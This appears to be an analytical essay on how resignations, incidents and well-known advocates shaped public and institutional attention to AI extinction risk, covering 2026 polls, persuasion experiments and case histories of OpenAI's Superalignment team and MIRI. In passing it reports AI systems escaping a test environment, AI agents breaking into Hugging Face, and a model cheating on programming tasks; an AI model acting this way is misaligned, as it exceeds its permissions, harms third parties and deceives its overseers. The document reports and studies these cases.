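Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in the weeks after the resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press poll in which 64% held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it.

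The reports on these polls give no figures for the same questions from before the resignation. The closest thing to a baseline is an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

A poll for Politico, taken from 13 to 15 September, was worded too differently for a comparison with the figure from the previous October to show whether opinion had changed. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of people said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% that it posed a significant risk of doing so and 26% a moderate risk. Together these make 63%, ten points above the October figure, but without the "moderate" group the total is 37%, 16 points below it.

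Trippenbach and colleagues found that about 60% of people in polls between 2023 and 2025 were already concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. Warnings may therefore have affected how urgent the subject seemed more than how many people agreed with them. David Shor's polling fits this, showing a sudden rise in AI's importance to voters. Because he asked about importance repeatedly, his series is better evidence than any single poll, but the resignation, Hubinger's reply and the executives' statements came too close together for weekly figures to separate their effects.

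### Incidents, signatories or single names

More than 1,000 people signed the employees' letter and Coxon was only one person, yet the record on Wikipedia came six weeks after the letter. This suggests that the number of people behind a warning doesn't determine how much attention it gets. A resignation gives reporters a person to write about, a sacrifice and a date. Coxon's message was also much more alarming. He wrote that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while the letter requested a mechanism to slow development. The comparison therefore can't show whether the letter would have drawn more attention if its wording had been more frightening.

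Amodei's title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", closely resembles that of the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and both documents ask for a slower pace. The employees may have supplied a proposal that executives could take up in September, once the public was paying attention. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this. The titles could also be similar because the phrase was already common inside the companies.

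Coxon was little known, and people far better known for this message had struggled to spread it. Soares said that it had "never broke[n] containment until now". Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning director, had released a documentary about AI risk in March and expected it to have a bigger impact than it did. After the resignation, friends and relatives began to call him for his opinion. Since his film was the same, something about the audience must have changed. Garfinkle (2026) takes this view in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, arguing that the message was old and people had finally become scared enough to believe it.

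The incidents are most likely what scared them. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have made the later warning more credible, but it did not produce the September peak by itself. A vice-president at a cybersecurity company said that the break-in and Anthropic's posts had together changed what customers asked about. Customers were now preparing to be hacked, whereas before they had assumed that attackers would leave them alone or fail.

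In September, a resignation came soon after an incident, and attention was much greater than on any of the other occasions. The resignations of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma drew less notice, and neither followed a recent incident on that scale. In July there was an incident but no comparable resignation. This pattern supports the idea that both an incident and a resignation were necessary for the attention seen in September.

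If that is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of the attention belonged to Coxon. Suppose an incident alone would have led to 10 extra articles, a resignation alone to 10, and both together to 100. Without either one, there would have been 90 fewer articles, so each has a counterfactual effect of 90, although there were only 100 extra articles in total. Coxon could have made a very large difference even if almost any other researcher's resignation that month would have had the same effect. This is a reasonable reading of events, but it is far from proven, because there are only four cases and they also differed in wording, timing and luck.

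Some allies of the Trump administration instead suspect that nonprofits worried about AI planned the resignation with Coxon and then amplified it to win regulation. Coxon says that he consulted others who had left AI companies but made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. Safety groups did spread his words, but many of the same groups existed in February, when Sharma's post reached about a million views, so their help alone cannot explain the hundredfold difference. Coxon's exclusive arrangement with the *Wall Street Journal* may explain some of it.

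### What governments and companies did next

Politicians in Washington first responded with statements. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asked for a special session of Congress on AI the day after the resignation, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence that month. President Trump opposed a slowdown, partly because he feared losing ground to China, and said that a strong and smart president was the only safeguard the country needed. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek profile of Coxon, reports that China dismissed the American executives' concerns as scaremongering. The public alarm led politicians to spend a larger share of their time on AI, but Downs's issue-attention cycle gives reason to doubt that this would last.

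Companies had taken some of their most concrete steps before Coxon spoke. Anthropic held back the public release of its model Mythos in April after the model escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI delayed parts of the development of its model Astra over concerns about cyberattacks. The Czech report *Jestli nezpomalíme, AI nás všechny zabije, varují pracovníci Anthropicu* (EuroZprávy.cz) describes both decisions. The companies were responding to what their systems had done or might do, so the September warnings cannot have caused these delays. The quickest response to the resignation was agreement among executives. Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown and independent monitoring, and Altman and Musk supported him.

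Prominence may have mattered more inside the industry than with the public. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, first compared asking an ordinary researcher about the end of the world to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. After Amodei's essay, he offered to help find the safeguards it proposed. Amodei, a chief executive, had persuaded him to engage where Coxon, a junior researcher, had not, but Amodei's essay also offered specific proposals to discuss, which Coxon's post lacked.

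## Experiments on speakers and messages

Delangue may have engaged with Amodei's essay because of who wrote it or because of what it proposed. An experiment can separate the speaker from the message by showing people the same words under different names. Much of the research on warnings about AI instead tests whole lectures, videos or articles, which present the speaker and the argument together.

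### Separating the speaker from the argument

In the ideal experiment, researchers write one warning about AI and randomly assign participants to three groups. The first group reads the warning under a famous scientist's name, the second reads it under an unknown engineer's name, and a control group reads nothing. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 100. Suppose the averages are 51, 48 and 40. Reading the warning under the engineer's name raises concern by 8 points, and the scientist's name adds another 3. Those 3 points are the messenger effect, which is the difference in response when the same message comes from different speakers. If researchers compared only the scientist's version with the control group, they would find a rise of 11 points, and readers might credit all of it to fame.

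Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment of this kind with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to read one of four short texts or, in the control group, nothing. Two texts described how AI could help the environment, for instance by making buildings more efficient, and two described how much energy it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows each text's effect relative to that average.

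| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the positive message to the negative one changed the average by about 50 points, while switching the messenger changed it by about 2 at most. The messenger clearly affected only one of the study's many outcomes. Praise for AI increased people's preference for AI-enabled fridges by 9 points more when it came from a scientist. With so many outcomes, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

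But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of who delivered the message. The positive message raised people's preference for AI-enabled thermostats by 15 points when it came from a scientist and by 7 when it came from a journalist, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a difference between the two. The messengers were also similar, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of science. Neither messenger was someone the participants already admired or disliked.

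Research on home heating found something similar. Brodeur and colleagues cite an experiment by Hafner and others (2019) that compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The choice of messenger did not affect which heating people preferred, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect. However, people have experience with heating their homes and none with extinction from AI, so they may rely more on who is speaking when the subject is AI.

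Politicians may have less influence over their own supporters in real news coverage than in experiments with artificial texts. According to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, such experiments commonly find that people adopt the positions of their party's leaders. But when the political scientist Rasmus Skytte (2025) tested real news coverage, most people barely changed their views on policy. One likely reason is that real articles contain more information about the policy, so readers rely less on their party's position. If the same is true of AI, an experiment that attaches a famous name to a single paragraph will exaggerate how much the name matters to people who read whole articles.

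Experiments can also understate a famous person's influence, because everyone in them has to read the message. In the invented example, if the warning were posted online where 1,000 people could see it, and 200 read it because the scientist wrote it, average concern across the 1,000 would rise by 2.2 points. If only 20 read the engineer's version, it would rise by 0.16 points. The scientist would have nearly 14 times the effect, although the name adds only 3 points among people who read the text. If the public chooses what to read by familiar names, as Merton's scientists did, much of an advocate's influence will come from getting people to read the argument in the first place.

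### Warnings from Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hawking

Tests with real AI figures have been less carefully controlled. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

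For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm calls the persuasive effect sizable and concludes that a real example was necessary to make catastrophic risks plausible. This supports the view that the summer's incidents prepared the public for Coxon's warning.

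Engagious's comparison of the two scripts is weak evidence about the three executives. The firm did not assign people to the scripts at random, and its summary gives no scores or group sizes. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Conservatives may have distrusted these particular men, or wanted evidence no matter who was speaking. The firm could have tested this by keeping the July script and randomly varying the names in it.

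The executives' warnings may have had little effect on support for policy. In the July groups, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. An advocate could have won their support for requiring companies to report incidents without convincing them of the danger.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, ran an earlier test in December 2022. It showed ten news articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 for each item (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% afterwards. The Observatory also asked them to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it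 for the first time.

The average was 40%. If every item had been equally effective, groups of 50 would usually have scored between about 26% and 54%, so the items probably differed, but by less than the full range suggests. There was no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI are likely to think of AI when asked what could end humanity, so some of the increase may reflect what was on their minds rather than a change in belief.

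The items included a CNN video and a CNBC article with Stephen Hawking's name in their headlines. In the comments on Otto's summary, Geoffrey Miller wrote that the video seemed especially effective and suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus replied that the article was mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable results, whereas about three-quarters of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. Kraus thought Barrat's skill as a speaker might explain the video's success. If so, Miller credited Hawking with the effect of a much less famous speaker, an error that Merton's work would lead us to expect.

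In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Two of them were articles in *Time*, so the magazine's reputation can't explain any difference between them. The one by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points, and the one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky was better known, but the articles also made different arguments, and only 50 people read each. Both articles raised concern by 1.3 points on a separate scale from 0 to 10.

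The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. About 30% of those who saw Fox News items ranked AI higher afterwards, compared with 52% of those who read *The Economist*, and participants trusted Fox less. But the Fox video raised estimates of extinction risk by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first test, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A sample with more conservatives might well have trusted Fox more.

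Comparing the two tests also shows how much awareness was changing outside the experiments. Before seeing any of the items, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. Part of the increase could be because the second test had no Dutch participants. The Observatory thinks news coverage of ChatGPT may explain the increase, although the pause letter had also appeared by then. Hinton had not yet left Google, so his warning can't have contributed.

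### A book and the people who promote it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title states the book's conclusion, so even people who never opened it could get the message. Their institute, MIRI, had by then turned from research towards persuading the public. The book gave MIRI's leaders an occasion for lectures and interviews, including an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 that also served as a survey.

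*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey conducted around a public event with Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each.

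About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
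|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up. The experts' average fell because of two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. They suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing, which might help them interpret human values.

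The simplest explanation for the overall pattern is that newcomers heard new arguments and experts heard familiar ones. But newcomers may also defer more to a confident author on a Harvard stage, so the pattern does not show whether Soares or his arguments moved them. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk may have been more inclined to say they had known little. A more informative test would randomly assign half the audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear an unknown researcher give the same talk.

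The study had no control group, so it can't show how much estimates would have changed after an hour's discussion with a sceptic, or just because people answered the question twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. They were also evaluating their own event, at which one of them spoke and the other moderated. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they tended to be less convinced than those who answered both, the reported increase is too large.

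There was also no later follow-up. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of the effects of such messages lasted. If the same were true at Harvard, the 6.4-point increase would shrink to about 3 points.

The audience was already unusually worried. Before Soares spoke, the median respondent at Harvard chose 40–60%, whereas AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without assuming that development would go largely unimpeded. The Harvard survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The event therefore seems to have strengthened existing support more than it won over opponents, since there were hardly any in the room. A book tour may mostly reach people like these.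 Reaching them could still matter if stronger conviction led some of them to donate, volunteer or change careers, which the survey did not ask about.

Advocates have also tried to reach other audiences through people already popular with those audiences. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, MIRI partly funded a month-long residency for online creators, which Yudkowsky and several internet celebrities visited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their content in that period to AI's effects on society. AI safety groups have also sponsored social media posts and worked with the author and YouTube star Hank Green.

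Some research on elections supports this approach. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies from the 1940s and 1950s which found that voters were influenced mainly by talking to respected people in their own communities. Creators whose viewers feel they know them may have a similar influence. If so, a hundred moderately popular creators could reach people one famous scientist would not. The organisers could test this by randomly choosing which creators post about AI in the first month and which in the second, then comparing what the two groups' audiences believe at the end of the first month.

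### Whether extinction is a persuasive message

An advocate's message may matter more than their reputation. Trippenbach and colleagues think a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may fail because reminders of death make people defensive. They admit they have no direct evidence of this reaction to messages about AI, but in October 2025 they tested which messages Americans thought would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

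Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. According to the abstract, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

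This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them works. One theme would come first and another last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, made people more likely to sign a petition. The ranking also depends on the wording, because each theme had only three messages. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored close to zero, meaning that people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

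Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and the result supports the strategy they recommend, so an independent replication would be useful. The finding is still believable, since most people have a job or know a child. The test did not vary the speaker, so it is unclear whether a warning about extinction would do better from Hinton than without a name, or whether the theme would rank last whoever delivered it.

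Critics of prominent advocates also object that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about AI's benefits, or none, as a control. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

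The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Unlike the ranking exercise, this study shows that such warnings can affect people, though modestly.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the warnings reduced concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risks also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence that the warnings distract people came from the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of the usual standard of significance after correction for the large number of tests. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher,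 a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attention. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, while editors have limited front-page space and legislators have limited time for hearings. If a famous scientist's warning about extinction takes up that space or time, coverage of present harms could fall even though readers remain just as worried about them.

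## Case histories of advocates who left or changed course

A few case histories provide the evidence on what happens to a research team when the person who argued for its budget leaves. Each covers one team or institution that lost its best-known supporter. Experiments can't show these effects because they measure what people think an hour or so after hearing a speaker.

Three cases are fairly well documented. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when both of its leaders resigned. MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy because its founders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. Rishi Sunak, who set up the first government AI safety institute as British prime minister, lost office in July 2024.

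### What a case history can show

The order of events is the most useful part of a case history. If a company cuts a team's budget in March and the team's leader resigns in June, the resignation did not cause the cut, though the cut may have caused the resignation. If the leader resigns in March and the company cuts the budget in June, the order is less conclusive, because the company may have planned the cut in February and told the leader.

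The reasons people give for leaving or changing course are also evidence, but people who resign tend to prefer reasons that make them look good, and so do their former managers. A reason is more believable if the person gave it beforehand or if it is embarrassing to admit.

It also matters whether the work continued somewhere else. If ten researchers leave one company for another, the first company loses ten people, but their research may be delayed only by the months they spent moving.

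An advocate's departure often coincides with other losses, which need to be considered separately. A team can lose computing power, money, or its mandate, meaning the organisation's instruction to work on that problem. A team that loses only its mandate might keep its staff and budget but have to test next month's product instead. The original problem then gets no more attention than if the team had closed.

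Unlike the studies of scientists who died, case histories have no matched group to show what would have happened otherwise, so they are better at ruling out an explanation than at proving one. The well-known cases also probably exaggerate how much damage a typical departure does, because they are known for the dramatic events that followed. Nobody writes the history of a team leader who was quickly replaced.

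### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI named Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

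The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the research. Other AI systems would help people judge its work during training, an approach called scalable oversight. The team also planned to train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests would catch them.

Its main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns and colleagues, appeared in December 2023. People supervising a superhuman system would be less capable than the system, so the researchers used a weak model to stand in for the human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. When they added a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was well above its teacher's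 level but below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. The approach worked much less well for training a model to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. The work was progress because it tested a method and measured the result, but it was a long way from controlling a superintelligent system. That month OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

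#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20%. Executives reviewed computing budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips in between.

One of these people also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due a little over 4% by the time it closed, just over ten months after it started. The team never came near 20%, but that does not by itself show that OpenAI was behind schedule.

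The refused requests are better evidence that executives did not intend to deliver the computing power, and once they dissolved the team, they could no longer give it any. OpenAI could still argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, because its announcement said that many teams would contribute. But it did not respond to Kahn's questions, and no public account seems to exist of how much computing power other teams used.

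#### Which losses came first

| Period | What happened | What the team lost |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2023 | Computing power was already short, according to one of Kahn's sources | Perhaps computing power |
| November 2023 | Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company | Its most senior leader, and perhaps goodwill |
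| November 2023 to May 2024 | The shortage got worse, according to five sources | Computing power |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25 | Its other leader and its mandate |

Most of Kahn's sources thought the loss of Sutskever mattered greatly, because nobody else on the team had enough influence in the company to win an argument over computing power. Schön's account of champions inside firms would predict this. The team had a public promise but no settled budget, so it depended on somebody powerful asking for what it needed.

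Others see the resignations as a result of support the team had already lost. Lawfare judged that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's reasons for leaving fit this reading. He had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, which suggests that its problems began well before he left.

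The shortage began before the two resignations in May, so the resignations did not bring down a well-supported team. The dates don't show whether Sutskever's absence from November caused the shortage, because he also tried and failed to remove the chief executive that month. Executives may have refused the team's requests because nobody senior was arguing for them, or because they resented a group whose leader had turned on their boss. An absence for an unrelated reason, such as illness, would have been much better evidence of whether losing a senior advocate caused the refusals.

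Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to blame management. They also had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or lose their equity. The public record may therefore leave out much of what former staff thought.

#### Other teams at the same company

What happened to other OpenAI teams makes the symptom reading somewhat more likely. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* presents this as part of a year of similar troubles. The case is ambiguous in the same way as Superalignment, because the leader left and the team was disbanded at the same time.

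The mission alignment team is a better test of whether a safety team closes because its leader leaves. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote its aim of making AI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later closed it and moved its seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, remained at OpenAI as chief futurist, so the team can't have closed because he left the company. OpenAI might well have closed Superalignment even if Sutskever had stayed. But mission alignment was much smaller and had a different job, and Achiam never had Sutskever's position in the company.

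Closing a separate team is not necessarily a loss for safety. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division to avoid isolating them. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this might work but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers who work alongside a model's developers have more chances to influence it, but they also have more reason to work on that model than on a future superintelligent one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by emphasizing tests of models in development over theories about later ones. So even if the researchers kept their jobs and gained computing power, there was no longer a team assigned to the four-year goal.

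#### What became of scalable oversight

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, within weeks to lead a team on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research, much the same programme he had led at OpenAI. OpenAI put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of Leike's former work, but Schulman left for Anthropic that August. Sutskever founded his own company. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August.

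The research also continued at OpenAI. In June 2024 its researchers published a paper on a model that helps people find mistakes in code, with Leike still among the authors. The team had presumably done much of that work before it closed. A March 2025 paper is stronger evidence of this. In it, a weaker model detected cheating on programming tasks by reading a stronger model's written reasoning. Two of its authors, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper.

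In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a related idea, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, who first proposed such debates while at OpenAI, later continued working on them at the British government's AI safety institute.

OpenAI lost people and Anthropic gained them, so the effect on scalable oversight can't be measured by looking at OpenAI alone. Whether the total effort fell is harder to determine, because neither company publishes how much staff or computing power it assigns to each problem. Few people work full time on weak-to-strong supervision, so the problem may still depend on one well-known person, Leike, who moved to Anthropic.

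### MIRI's turn from research to public persuasion

Eliezer Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI but lost confidence in the research that had made it known. For the people doing that research, this may have been worse than if he had resigned.

#### Why its leaders changed course

MIRI had changed direction several times before. By its own account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would be more moral. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such systems safe. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it put most of its effort into a more engineering-based programme, which Nate Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed".

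Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main research programme seven years before the team working on it left. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation incredibly grim and wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change publicly in early 2024. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

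MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the organization's change of course. Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. Unlike some of their colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares also thought people were not yet capable of solving the problem and should first find ways to increase human intelligence.

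Much of the new hope came from the public's response in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. In its strategy update, MIRI also described the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as apparently "pivotal" in making people take extinction risk seriously.

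This is unusually direct evidence of prominent advocates influencing another organisation. MIRI gave the response to warnings like Hinton's as a reason for changing its work, whereas news and search data could not isolate the effect of his warning. The warnings increased public attention to AI risk and helped convince MIRI that its time was better spent on persuasion than on research. They may therefore have slightly reduced attention to agent foundations.

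A MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the strategy update, arguing that research was the institute's greater advantage in the long run and that stronger technical arguments could persuade regulators and company leaders. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical work.

#### What the researchers lost

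The Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Yudkowsky and Soares had set up and sponsored the team, but had grown more doubtful that its work would produce important results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that a complete separation made most sense.

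A lack of money does not seem to have been the cause. A summary of MIRI (2024), the institute's end-of-year update, put its reserves at about two years of spending. After the team lost its mandate, its members lost their salaries, and one newsletter reader asked how they were "going to eat".

In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Since January, deciding his team's future and then applying for jobs and grants had taken up much of his research time. He had no grant yet, so he asked readers for monthly donations. At $50 a month, the highest level he first offered, he would have needed 167 donors for a salary of $100,000. A reader persuaded him to add a $500 level, and somebody promptly signed up for it.

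Demski planned to continue the same research. His main question was when an intelligent system that could rewrite itself would preserve its safety properties. A system cannot predict in detail what a successor at least as intelligent as itself will do, so it needs some general reason to trust its successor. People face the same difficulty with AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

He also saw an advantage in leaving, because MIRI had kept some of its research secret and he thought this had slowed the work by depriving it of criticism. He intended to publish more and to hold some of his research calls in public. Another commenter, who was helping the researchers look for a legal sponsor, at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, but decided after talking to the team that an organisation that believed in the work would be a healthier place for it.

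#### Who carried the work on

Work on agent foundations continued after the separation. Orthogonal, a small European non-profit, had set out to pursue it before then. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* listing includes a mathematical paper by Vanessa Kosoy from April 2026 and further posts up to August, but it doesn't show how many researchers had salaries.

In 2026 a group of theorists joined Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes their aim as continuing the tradition around MIRI, including the work on self-modifying systems that Demski had described. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*), which supports the whole organisation and not only the agent foundations team.

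About two years therefore passed before a well-funded organisation took up this research again. This partly resembles the arrival of outsiders after a leading biomedical scientist's death, but the new team says it is continuing an existing tradition rather than bringing in outside ideas. Unlike a scientist who has died, Yudkowsky could also still discourage others from working on the subject. He remained the best-known person associated with it while saying that nobody would solve the problem in time, which gave funders and students a reason to avoid it.

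#### Was his loss of confidence a cause or a symptom?

There is a strong case that the founders' loss of confidence caused the research team's separation from MIRI. The institute had money, the researchers wanted to continue, and MIRI gave this reason in its own newsletter. Malo Bourgon had become chief executive in 2023, but the team still depended on the support of Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI had partly gone through what Weber called routinisation, since it had offices and a chief executive who was not the founder, but this protected the institute and not the research.

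The founders' pessimism also had causes that would have affected any leader. By 2023 the most capable systems were large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and theories of idealised reasoners were little help in making them safe. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. Someone who believed that would have good reason to doubt a research programme that might take thirty, and a less famous director might have closed the team in 2020.

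Both readings can be true. Yudkowsky's views probably determined when MIRI ended its support, while changes in AI made it likely that some leader would eventually do so. In December 2024, a forum user named Roko asked what MIRI was doing, and a member of its communications team listed policy work and "some alignment research (though much less than before)". By mid-2026, its projects included AI StopWatch, a daily digest of AI news that MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes as a way to interest people who know nothing about the risk of extinction.

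### Rishi Sunak and the British institute

Sunak contributed to AI safety in 2023 by spending public money and convening other governments, not by doing research. His government provided an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world.

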